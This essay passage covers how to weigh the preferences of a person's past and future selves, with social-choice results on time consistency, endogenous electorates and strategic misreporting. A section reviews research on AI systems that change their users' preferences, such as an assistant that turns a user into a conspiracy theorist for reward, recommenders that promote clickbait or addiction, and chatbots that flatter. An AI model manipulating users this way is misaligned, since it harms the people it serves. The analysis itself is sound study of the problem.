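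Millner and Heal show that the rule that reduces an evaluator's influence because it is impatient can also be described as one with constant weights, if we measure each evaluator's welfare over the whole stream from the first date. The reduction may therefore be less unfair than it seems. In a steady stream, the first period accounts for half of everything the impatient evaluator cares about, but only a tenth for the patient evaluator. Once that period is over, the impatient evaluator has already had much of what it wanted.

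*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2018) models people who pool their savings. If they share consumption efficiently, their weights change by the same rule. Millner and Heal presented this rule as the only one that keeps a weighted sum of exponential discounters consistent, but Ma (2023), in a correction also titled *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, gives an example in which other weights also work.

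The justification is weaker when the evaluators are successive selves. A motive that lasts throughout a person's life can get its share early and give way later, but the 70-year-old self didn't exist at 30 and so couldn't have had an early share. Millner and Heal think that time invariance is often a bad assumption for a fixed group but more plausible for decisions made by successive generations, and successive selves are in some ways more like generations.

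### The Procrastinator's Peril

With constant weights, a person can go on reversing their plans indefinitely. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example he calls the "Procrastinator's Peril". His paper is about artificial agents that pursue several objectives, but the example is a familiar human one. Each day, someone can work or play. Play is worth 0.5 on the day, with a discount factor of 0.5. Work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. The person adds the two values together:

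| Schedule | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 + … | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best schedule is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same table, so they play again. They end up always playing, which is the worst of the four schedules.

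Foreseeing this doesn't help. Each day's value is added separately, so playing today is worth 0.2 more than working today, whatever the person expects to do later. Foresight could keep Pettigrew off social media, but here working today does nothing to stop the person from playing tomorrow. They have to bind themselves in advance or be able to stick to a plan.

Pitis proves a general impossibility theorem. He assumes that each evaluator satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory and is time consistent, and asks for a combined preference that:

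1. satisfies the same axioms and is also time consistent;
2. satisfies Pareto indifference;
3. exists for every set of evaluators who meet these requirements, and gives each of them some influence;
4. doesn't depend on how the person reached their present situation.

No combined preference meets all these requirements, except in trivial cases with too few possible courses of action. By Harsanyi's theorem, the first two requirements make the combined value a weighted sum, and the fourth keeps the weights the same over time. Time consistency means the combined value equals today's reward plus a combined discount factor, γ, times the value of what follows.

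We can calculate in two ways how much evaluator 1's view of the future counts today. If we first add up the evaluators and then separate today from the future, it counts for w₁γ₁. If we do these steps in the opposite order, it counts for w₁γ. So γ₁ = γ. The same argument for evaluator 2 gives γ₂ = γ, so the two discount factors must be equal. But the third requirement is that the rule also work when they differ.

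The theorem no longer holds if the weights can depend on history. Evaluator 1's new weight times γ then has to equal w₁γ₁, and similarly for evaluator 2. So the ratio between their weights is multiplied each period by the ratio of their discount factors, as in Millner and Heal's rule. In the example, play and work each start with a weight of 1, which falls to 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work on the second day. Playing is then worth 0.25 and working 0.27, so the person works. They have to track only one extra number for each evaluator.

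### What it costs to escape

History-dependent weights preserve consistency by making the person carry out the judgment they made at the start. If the 30-year-old fixes the weights, the 70-year-old has to follow them even after coming to disagree. Pitis thinks this is a strong reason not to rely on consistency for long-term plans, since it gives the first decision-maker too much control.

He suggests a compromise called historical discounting, in which the person at each step mixes the weights they inherited with the ones they would choose afresh. To test it, he imagines someone who enjoys playing every day but over ten days gradually comes to want to play only once every ten days.

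| Share of inherited weights kept at each step | What the person does | Value by the first day's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |
| 98% | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 50% | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0% | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |

At 98%, the later preferences eventually prevail and the first self loses almost nothing, but only because it barely cares about the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.9, something 50 periods away keeps 0.5% of its value, compared with 61% at 0.99. A 30-year-old who cares a lot about their old age would have much more to lose by sharing control of it.

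We could instead require all the selves to have the same discount factor. Pitis raises the possibility of an "objective" time preference that would replace the evaluators' own. Sidgwick's impartiality between times would set the factor at 1, which is workable in a finite life. Some apparent differences in patience may be differences in circumstances. If a 70-year-old discounts next year more than a 30-year-old does because the 70-year-old is more likely to die before then, the two don't disagree about values. Both can accept the same estimate of the chance of living from 74 to 75. But if one self minds waiting more than the other, giving them the same factor overrules a preference that the voting model was supposed to count.

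If the person gave up Pareto, they could use the average factor of 0.7. They would then choose plan A over plan B, although the evaluators with factors of 0.5 and 0.9 both prefer B. Those evaluators have different reasons, but neither relies on a mistaken belief about what B involves. Unlike the agreement about the flat and the village station, their agreement on B looks like a bargain that works for both.

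A person could also accept the inconsistency. That may be reasonable when little is at stake, or when the reversal happens because a new self has taken over and has its own claim to decide. In the choice between 10 and 14, the person only gets a smaller benefit slightly earlier. But the procrastinator ends up with 1.00 instead of 3.20 without any change in preferences, so we can't defend the result by saying that a later self had a claim to decide. Jackson and Yariv conclude that groups whose members differ in patience need commitment devices unless they are willing to accept reversals.

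For choices about when a single reward will arrive, another option is to average the evaluators' certainty equivalents. In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) consider rewards whose date is uncertain. An evaluator's certainty equivalent is the definite date that it considers exactly as good as the uncertain one. Suppose a reward is equally likely to come now or in two periods. An evaluator with a discount factor of 0.5 values this at (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625 of the reward's full value, which equals its value after a delay of 0.68 periods. For an evaluator with a discount factor of 0.9, the equivalent delay is 0.95 periods. The average of the two delays is about 0.81 periods.

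Mu and colleagues show that averaging certainty equivalents satisfies Pareto and stationarity, and that every combined preference that satisfies both has this form. So the person can give weight to both evaluators without reversing their choices. But their combined preference no longer fits expected discounted utility, the standard theory for such gambles. In the example, the average delay of 0.81 periods implies a discount factor of about 0.68. If the reward is instead equally likely to come now or in ten periods, the average delay is about 2.37 periods, which implies a factor of about 0.77, so no single factor fits both gambles. The method also covers only one reward at a time, while most choices between lives involve benefits and harms spread over many years.

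## When the choice decides which selves will exist

Selves who discount the future differently can still form a fixed list of voters, but some choices change the list, such as Pettigrew's decision about whether to adopt a child. He disliked the prospect of having less time for his friends. But he had watched some of them become parents and come to value time with their child more than time with their friends, without liking their friends any less.

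Suppose someone at 30 mildly prefers to stay childless, and will have selves at 40, 50, 60 and 70 whether or not they become a parent. All four later selves will prefer whichever option the person chooses.

| Choice at 30 | Votes for parenthood | Votes for childlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Become a parent | 4 | 1 |
| Stay childless | 0 | 5 |

The electorate is endogenous, meaning that its membership depends on the option chosen, and each option wins the vote of the electorate it creates. May's theorem gives a good reason to use majority rule when there are only two options, but majority rule doesn't determine which row of the table the person should use.

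The reverse can also happen, with each option creating later selves who would vote against it. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel that would meet her current literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, so she would then think the novel wasn't good enough and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

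Another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah, shows that winning this kind of vote can be a poor reason for a choice. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She now strongly prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would rather have had them than any other child. If she waits, she will presumably feel the same about the child she has then. Whichever she chooses, her later selves will probably approve, even though waiting seems clearly better.

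Big Think's *The Temporal Democracy of Self-Slices* proposes an informal version of the voting model, in which every self from the moment of decision onward has a vote. The post concedes that a decision can create or prevent some of these selves, but suggests that people can usually estimate how things would otherwise have gone. That doesn't solve the problem here, because the person deciding about parenthood could foresee both electorates perfectly and still not know which one to consult.

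### Who should vote?

One option is to count only the selves who exist whatever the person chooses. In the parenthood case, these are the present self and any past selves we include. If the past selves had no view about children, childlessness wins. This rule also gives the right answer for Deborah. But it ignores later selves who would hate the life chosen for them. Suppose a medical career would make someone loathe medicine by 50. The self who loathes it exists only if the person chooses medicine, so its unhappiness doesn't count against that choice.

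The rule also depends on when two possible selves count as the same self. We could say that the person will have a 40-year-old self whatever they choose, and that the choice affects only that self's preferences. That self then gets a vote, but we still don't know which of its two possible sets of preferences to count.

We could instead give a vote to every self who might exist. Childlessness then wins by five votes to four, because the two groups of later selves cancel out and the present self breaks the tie. But the result depends on how we list the possibilities. If we list adopting, fostering and conceiving separately, and each would create four different selves who favor parenthood, parenthood wins by twelve to five. We could prevent this by giving the selves created by parenthood the same total weight as the selves created by childlessness. The two groups then cancel out when each is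 unanimous, so the present self decides.

Counting only the future selves who will actually exist is no better. If the person is going to become a parent, then under this rule they should become one, and if they are going to stay childless, they should stay childless. Cheragh, by contrast, will violate the rule whatever she does.

Pettigrew averages the selves within each possible set, then takes the expectation over the sets. In his "Careers" example, each person's two possible future selves are equally likely whichever career they choose. But the choice to become a parent largely determines which selves will exist. If we overlook this, the person's prediction about what they will do can settle what they should do.

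Suppose each self gives 2 points to its preferred option and 1 to the other. Among the selves who exist if the person becomes a parent, parenthood averages 1.8 points and childlessness 1.2. Among those who exist if they stay childless, parenthood averages 1 and childlessness 2. Someone who thinks they are 50% likely to become a parent gets expected scores of 1.4 for parenthood and 1.6 for childlessness. Someone who thinks they are 80% likely gets 1.64 and 1.36. So by expected score, the second person should become a parent and the first should not, only because the second thinks they are more likely to become one.

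Pettigrew's rule for utilities avoids this problem, because it assesses each option using the probabilities that would hold if the person chose it. Suppose the person at 30 values childlessness at 6 and parenthood at 4. If they become a parent, there is a 90% chance that they will come to value parenthood at 9, and a 10% chance that they will still value it at 4. If they stay childless, they will still value that at 6. For simplicity, we can treat the rest of their life as one later self, with the same weight as the present one:

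- Parenthood: 0.9 × (4 + 9)/2 + 0.1 × (4 + 4)/2 = 6.25
- Childlessness: (6 + 6)/2 = 6

Parenthood wins narrowly, and would lose if the chance of the change were below 80%.

This rule can give Cheragh an answer because it counts only how much later selves value the life they get, not whether they would have preferred the other one. Suppose she now values writing the novel at 8 and not writing it at 5. Her later self will value having written it at 3 if she writes it, and not having written it at 5 if she doesn't. Writing averages 5.5 and not writing averages 5, so she should write the novel even though she will wish she hadn't. If Deborah's later self would value having either child about equally, the rule favors waiting, because her present self strongly prefers it.

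### Totals and averages

When options create different numbers of selves, it also matters whether we add utilities or average them. Suppose parenthood changes the person's outlook more often and so creates four later selves, while childlessness creates two. As before, the person at 30 gives parenthood a utility of 4 and childlessness a utility of 6. Every later self gives its own life a utility of 6.

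| Life | Utilities | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenthood | 4, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 28 | 5.6 |
| Childlessness | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 6 |

Parenthood has the higher total only because more selves exist to value it. The ranking by total also depends on the zero point of the scale. If we subtract 10 from every utility, no self's preferences change, but the totals become −22 for parenthood and −12 for childlessness, so childlessness ranks higher. The averages become −4.4 and −4 and keep their order. To use totals, we would need a meaningful zero, such as the point at which adding another self makes a life neither better nor worse.

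Averaging has a different problem. Suppose three selves each value a life at 6 and don't care whether it lasts another ten years. If it does, a fourth self will exist and value the life at 5. The average falls to 5.75, so averaging counts against the extra decade even if the fourth self is glad to be alive.

Weighting selves by how long they last would stop parenthood from gaining votes just by changing someone's outlook more often. But it wouldn't settle whether a longer life should count for more, since the person could still either add up the weighted utilities or average them over the years lived.

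### When an AI system can change its user

Machines and other people can also influence which selves come to exist. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI system whose actions can change the preferences of the person it is supposed to help.

Researchers often represent a system's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the system takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a fixed reward function gives the step a score. The aim is to find a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues introduce the Dynamic Reward MDP, in which the reward function can change too:

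M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of the person's possible "cognitive states". Each one, written θ, includes anything that affects how they evaluate what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a will move the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
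- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person in cognitive state θ would give to that step.

Each θ is like a possible self, and the system's policy helps determine which selves exist. Different selves can score the same step differently, and a self can score steps that happen when it doesn't exist. A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every self that could come about. Someone then has to decide how to score a whole history of states, actions and selves.

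Carroll and colleagues argue that we can't avoid this decision by treating the person's cognitive state as part of the state of the world and using an ordinary MDP. Doing so either leaves open whose evaluation to use or implicitly assumes that each self should score its own step. They prove that once we have chosen a way to score histories, we can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary MDP. So the mathematics can represent changing preferences, but we still have to choose the scoring rule.

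### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In their main example, an AI system can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can either influence Bob or do nothing. Influencing him makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing leaves him with his original outlook or returns him to it. Each act of influence scores −100 by his original preferences, even when he is already a conspiracy theorist, and 100 by his altered preferences.

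Suppose Bob scores each step according to the preferences he has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call the sum of these scores real-time reward. Over a horizon of H steps, it is:

U = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

If the system influences Bob at each of H steps, he scores the first step at −100 and each later step at 100, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

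| Steps | All scored by original preferences | Real-time reward | All scored by altered preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −200 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | −300 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | −1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

When the horizon is longer than two steps, the policy with the most real-time reward influences Bob at every step. Later selves, who exist only because the system overrode his original self, then outvote that original self.

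Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible reward functions and a change from one to the other is permanent. They assume finitely many states and actions whose outcomes are certain. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward will cause the change whenever its horizon is long enough. This is because the reward lost in making the change is finite, while the gain keeps growing as the horizon lengthens.

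Maximizing real-time reward can even lead a system to influence a person in a way that every self opposes. In another of their examples, the original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the altered self scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points. Over three steps, doing nothing throughout gives a total reward of 15, while influencing the person twice and then doing nothing gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore influences the person, because the altered self scores both options higher than the original self does.

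The same thing can happen under Pettigrew's rule. Suppose someone values childlessness at 5 and parenthood at 0, but as a parent would value childlessness at 25 and parenthood at 20. If they stay childless, their values won't change. With equal weights, parenthood averages 10 (0 now and 20 later) and childlessness averages 5 (5 now and 5 later), even though every possible self prefers childlessness. Averaging utilities satisfies weak Pareto when the list of selves is fixed and every self is assigned the same probabilities, but it can violate weak Pareto when each option has its own list, even if the probabilities are the same.

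A defender of the rule could say that the person has good reason to become a parent because they would value their life much more as one. Carroll and colleagues think a system should instead respect the judgment on which all the person's selves agree. Their view seems more persuasive here, because the case for parenthood depends entirely on comparing the levels of different selves' utilities, while we can know that every self prefers childlessness without any such comparison. As with Aneri's choice of career, a mistake about one self's zero point could reverse the rule's result.

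### An ambition and a workout

One way to protect Bob is to use his original preferences throughout. Carroll and colleagues call this initial reward, and it lets the first self decide for all the later ones. It works if Bob starts with his natural outlook. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will change him back if he loses interest. They call this reward lock-in. Periodically asking Bob for his current preferences may not help, because a locked-in Bob would ask to stay as he is.

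Initial reward can also lead a system to change the preferences it is meant to satisfy. In the "Writer's curse", which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and he would dislike being a poet once he became one. A system that maximizes initial reward will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he then scores each step at −10. A system that maximizes real-time reward will leave him alone. So by Carroll and colleagues' own assessment, initial reward gives the right result for Bob if he starts with his natural outlook and the wrong one for Derek, while real-time reward does the opposite.

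Carroll and colleagues argue that we may not be able to find one rule that works in every case by looking only at the mathematics. In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. If it does, she becomes energized and wants the nudges, even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues describe her case as mathematically identical to Bob's, but many people who object to the influence on Bob would think the nudge is fine. If those people are right about both cases, a rule that uses only the scores and probabilities must get one of them wrong.

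One could reply that the model omits important facts, such as whether the system deceived the person or whether the person could easily resist. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that anyone could collect all the missing information in practice. The voting model is also incomplete, since the table for the parenthood case doesn't show whether the later selves came to prefer parenthood through loving a child or through manipulation.

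### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give an AI system. Each can be read as a rule about whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Failure they report |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each self scores the step at which it exists | Often rewards changing the person, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The last self scores every step | Ignores earlier objections, so it gives the system free rein to influence the person |
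| Initial reward | The first self scores every step | Can lock in its preferences, or leave later selves as unhappy as Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would probably have had without the system | Can't help the person improve on those selves, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each self scores its own step, but the system may not alter how the person's evaluations would have developed | Rules out helpful change, and may allow little except inaction |
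| Myopic reward | The current self scores the next step only | Can still favor harmful influence, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen self, perhaps an idealized one, scores every step | Someone has to choose that self, and the system may still change the person into someone else |
| ParetoUD | Every self who could exist can veto a policy it considers worse than inaction | May permit nothing except inaction |

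Natural shifts reward fails in Derek's case because it counts only the evaluations of the selves he would have had without the system. Those selves are ambitious, write no poetry, and all want him to be a poet, so the evaluation of the poet who dislikes his life isn't counted. Constrained real-time reward avoids this by forbidding the system from turning him into that poet.

A system with myopic reward never looks ahead, so it can't sacrifice Bob's present wishes for his future approval, but it can still influence users in harmful ways that are rewarded immediately. In another example, clickbait appeals to a user now but leaves them disillusioned with later recommendations. A myopic system chooses the clickbait, while one with a longer horizon may avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon can also make other harmful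 strategies possible, such as getting users addicted.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is really myopic. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, choosing the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. That prediction depends on which videos it will recommend next. Each time its designers retrain it on the results of its own recommendations, it learns more about which sequences keep people watching. Carroll and colleagues show that if its estimates are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session.

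ParetoUD is their own proposal, and the one most similar to a vote among all possible selves. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. If EU_θ(π) is the expected total score that self θ gives to policy π, then π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ that could come about.

The system then chooses a policy from this group that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other policy in the group is better for one self and at least as good for the rest. Suppose Taylor is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The stuck self likes both options equally, and the cook and the teacher would each prefer their own career. But all three think staying stuck would be worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to encourage either career, without comparing how strong the selves' preferences are.

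For Bob, Derek and Diana, though, it permits only inaction. In the earlier example, if inaction leads to childlessness, the veto also forbids a system from encouraging parenthood because the 30-year-old mildly objects, however much the later selves would value being parents. The veto protects people from manipulation, but it also strongly favors whatever would have happened anyway. Someone still has to decide what counts as inaction, which can be difficult for a product that people use every day.

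Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalization of Pettigrew's test for nudges, which requires the person to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. The government that manipulates someone into adopting a child fails this test, although the grateful parent would approve afterward.

### What happens in real systems?

The theorem and examples show that, under the stated assumptions, each objective fails in at least one case, but they don't show how often such cases occur. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows how the person's evaluations can change and how its actions would affect them. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the normative problem remains even with perfect information. But a real system that couldn't predict how Bob would change might not find the strategy in the example.

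Carroll and colleagues' comparisons between the eight objectives and current training methods are also approximate. They argue that training recommenders for long-term engagement resembles real-time reward, because users click according to what they want at the time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains chatbots on people's comparisons of responses. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have affected their views. But if we count each reply as a single step, the method looks more like myopic reward. They also make simplifying assumptions, including that the system can infer the person's cognitive state from the information it has.

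As evidence from deployed systems, Carroll and colleagues cite earlier work on chatbots that flatter users and on clickbait in recommenders, and say that both are consistent with their analysis's predictions. Neither shows that a system has created a new voter in the sense used here. A chatbot can win approval by agreeing with opinions the user already holds, and clickbait can exploit existing curiosity. Their definition of influence is also broad, because a cognitive state includes beliefs and emotions. A system that only cheers someone up has influenced them by this definition, but the person may still want exactly the same life.

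### Several people whose tastes can change

The same problem arises when a system serves a group. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) describes an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, the scoring rule records how often each friend has been to their preferred type of restaurant. It then multiplies all these numbers together, treating each friend at each check as a separate individual. Multiplying gives the assistant a low score if it neglects one friend or leaves someone's turn until much later.

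This works well if the friends' tastes stay the same. Suppose each of the five prefers a different type of restaurant. Over the first ten dinners, the assistant can take each friend to their favorite twice, for a score of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. But suppose that before the first dinner, it could persuade them all to prefer pizza, and the rule used their new tastes. Ten pizza dinners would then score 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000, so the assistant would score far higher by changing the friends' tastes than by taking turns.

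Klassen and colleagues note this danger: less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, so a system could have an incentive to manipulate people. They add that a system could change a group's preferences by affecting who belongs to it. Carroll and colleagues point to a similar problem in a 2013 model of collective choice by Parkes and Procaccia. The best policy in that model may start with actions that everyone dislikes, if those actions lead people to agree later.

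## When the present self misreports

The rules so far assume that each self's preferences are known. An AI assistant would have to learn them mostly from its user, who may want a particular result. Voting theorists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, although their voters are separate people who each fill in one ballot.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A voter manipulates a rule by submitting a false ranking and so getting a winner they truly prefer to the one an honest ranking would have produced. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever do this. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a long-standing conjecture that no significant voting system can rule out manipulation if chance plays no part in it. Mark Satterthwaite published the same result in 1975. As List states the theorem, no rule meets all five of these conditions:

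1. It accepts every profile of complete and transitive orderings.
2. At least three different options can win.
3. It always picks exactly one winner.
4. No voter is a dictator, who always gets their favorite among the options that can win.
5. It is strategy-proof.

Arrow's theorem is about combined rankings, but this one applies even if the person only needs a choice.

Endriss (2019), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, proves it using a condition called strong monotonicity. The condition requires that if x wins, and voters then change their rankings without moving any option from below x to above it, x still wins. If a rule violates this, we can change the rankings one voter at a time until some voter's change makes another option, y, win. Leaving ties aside, if that voter preferred y to x before the change, they could have gained by submitting the new ranking instead of the old one.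 If they preferred x to y, they still do, so they can now gain by submitting the old ranking. Every strategy-proof rule is therefore strongly monotonic, and a separate theorem shows that if three or more options can all win, only dictatorships are strongly monotonic.

The theorem doesn't predict that voters will lie. List notes that to manipulate a vote, people need to know others' preferences in detail and have enough computing power to find the best false ranking, which can be very hard to calculate under some rules. These obstacles are smaller within one life. The calculation is easy with five selves, and a 30-year-old probably knows more about their own past and likely future than most voters know about strangers.

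There are also exceptions. Majority rule is strategy-proof when there are only two options, and Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that rules based on the median can be strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked.

### Changing a preference to win the vote

Pettigrew says tactical voting can't arise when we combine the selves' true rankings, with one exception he calls "preference-management". A self might change what it actually wants to sway the result in its favor.

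In his Careers example, Ann currently wants most to be a police officer, but the expected Borda count favors librarian. Suppose she now manages to make librarian her least favorite career, and each career that was below it moves up one place:

| Career | Current self's points, before | Current self's points, after | Expected score, before | Expected score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 5 | 5 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
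| Librarian | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Carpenter | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Actor | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Ranger | 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

Police officer now wins, although its own score hasn't changed. Ann could get the same result by moving librarian down only to third place, which would cut its score to 4.

Pettigrew doubts that people can easily do this, and doesn't think the possibility is a strong reason to reject the Borda count. Ann can't just decide to dislike books, though she could stop reading and spend her evenings with police recruits. If that worked, she really would be less happy as a librarian, at least for a while, so it would be right to count her new dislike. Her reason for acquiring it still seems unfair. Her later selves might share the dislike too, in which case she would have changed their votes as well as her own.

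Something similar can happen in law. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) points out that strategy-proofness mostly doesn't matter for community standards, because people don't directly report their standards to a court. But they could sometimes change their standards to influence a future community standard.

A self can also gain by misreporting when utilities are averaged. In the example where the older self strongly preferred the farm, the city averaged 5 and the farm 6.5. If the 30-year-old reported a utility of 14 for the city instead of 10, the city would average 7 and win. *The Limits of Tolerance* concludes that people shouldn't use averages when the parties care about the outcome and can misrepresent their preferences.

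### One voter with every ballot

With an assistant, Ann can just say she dislikes books instead of learning to dislike them. Pettigrew's argument no longer protects the rule, because the assistant has only her reports, not her true rankings. She also tells it what she used to want and what she expects to want. Suppose she reports her current ranking honestly but claims that her first possible future self would put police officer first and librarian second, when the reverse is true. Police officer then wins by 4.5 to 4.25.

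The median rule is a better test, because it is strategy-proof when each voter reports only their own ideal. In the example of weekly working hours, the 30-year-old wants 55 hours and the median is 40:

| Report by the 30-year-old | Ideal at 30 | At 40 | At 50 | At 60 | At 70 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 55 | 50 | 40 | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| Exaggerates their own ideal | 80 | 50 | 40 | 25 | 10 | 40 |
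| Misreports the 60-year-old | 55 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Misreports the 60- and 70-year-olds | 55 | 50 | 40 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

If the 30-year-old exaggerates their own ideal, the result doesn't change. But one false prediction moves it by ten hours, and two give the 30-year-old exactly what they want.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the difference. It shows that a rule is strategy-proof exactly when each voter in effect gets their favorite item from a menu that depends only on the other voters' reports. Here, the other four ideals give the 30-year-old a menu of 25 to 40 hours, so the best they can get is 40. Misreporting the 60-year-old's ideal as 50 changes the menu to 40 to 50 hours. A voter's own report can't change their menu, but the 30-year-old can change theirs because they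 also supply the other reports.

A better voting rule can't fix this problem. If the present self supplies every self's ranking and cares only about its own, it can get any result the rule allows by reporting rankings that produce it. The only rules it can't exploit are those that already give it its favorite among the possible results. This is true even with two options, where majority rule normally gives voters no reason to misreport. Fernando at 30 could tell an assistant that he will still want to give to charity at 70, and the vote on his pension would become unanimous.

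He has a reason to lie only if the assistant would otherwise act against his present wishes. But an assistant that simply did what he asked would not protect his 70-year-old self.

### Lies, mistakes and advocacy

Many false predictions are honest. Krügel and Uhl (2021), in *The Behavioral Economics of Intrapersonal Conflict*, review research on projection bias, the tendency to expect one's future preferences to be too much like one's present ones. People seem to know which way their tastes will change but to underestimate how far. In a formula from a 2003 paper by George Loewenstein and colleagues:

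predicted utility = (1 − α) × true future utility + α × utility given present tastes

Here α is between 0 and 1, and a person with no bias has an α of 0.

In one study, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Their choices reflected how hungry they expected to be by then, but those who were hungry when they chose also picked unhealthy snacks more often. In another, the colder the weather was when people ordered winter items from a catalog, the more likely they were to return them. The studies that Krügel and Uhl review mostly concern passing states such as hunger, so we can't apply an α estimated from them to a change of values over thirty years.

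Still, even a moderate bias could matter as much as a lie. Suppose each self's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal hours, and α is 0.5. The 30-year-old then honestly predicts ideals of 52.5, 47.5, 40 and 32.5 hours for the later selves, which raises the median from 40 to 47.5.

Krügel and Uhl argue that the same evidence has another explanation. People may predict their later preferences correctly but disagree with them, and so act on their present ones. Someone might order a custom surfboard in summer even though they know that by winter they will wish they had spent the money on a snowboard. None of the studies could rule this out, because they observed people's choices but not their intentions.

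This kind of disagreement is legitimate if the person is open about it. A 30-year-old can say, "I'll want to work 25 hours at 60, but I think that would be a waste of my abilities." They can argue that the 60-year-old's wishes should count for less, or try to develop habits that will keep them ambitious. An assistant could ask separately what the person expects to want and what they think should happen. The answers would help distinguish a mistaken prediction from a disagreement, but someone trying to deceive the assistant would answer the first question falsely.

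Tactical voting isn't always dishonest, either. List describes Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees's distinction between sincere and insincere manipulation. Ralph Nader supporters who voted for Al Gore in 2000 to stop George W. Bush were sincere in this sense, because they backed a compromise they preferred to the likely winner. In the same way, the 30-year-old in the running example could back the farm to avoid a life of travel. But falsely predicting what the 70-year-old will want isn't sincere, even if it leads to a compromise, because the 30-year-old is then casting the 70-year-old's vote.

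### Research on learning from strategic feedback

Researchers who train AI systems on human feedback have recently begun to worry about dishonest reports. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses a finding that standard methods can implicitly combine annotators' preferences by something like a Borda count. That gives annotators a reason to misreport, much as it does Ann.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labelers who each want the trained system to suit them. They show that two existing methods for learning from diverse preferences aren't strategy-proof. With one of them, a single dishonest labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, for example by claiming to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

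Preventing misreports can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an argument based on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that with k labelers, any strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. They avoid this limit by adding assumptions about which outcomes are possible. Their method estimates each labeler's preferences, takes the median for each feature, and allows cautiously for errors in the estimates. Under these assumptions, it is approximately strategy-proof and approaches the best possible result as the numbers of labelers and samples grow. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also offers a guarantee weaker than strategy-proofness, which limits how much a group can gain by misreporting.

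These methods assume that each voter supplies their own data. If one user supplied the data for five selves, that user could manipulate the median of the five as easily as the median of working hours. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) allows preferences to change over time, but the preferences belong to many separate workers.

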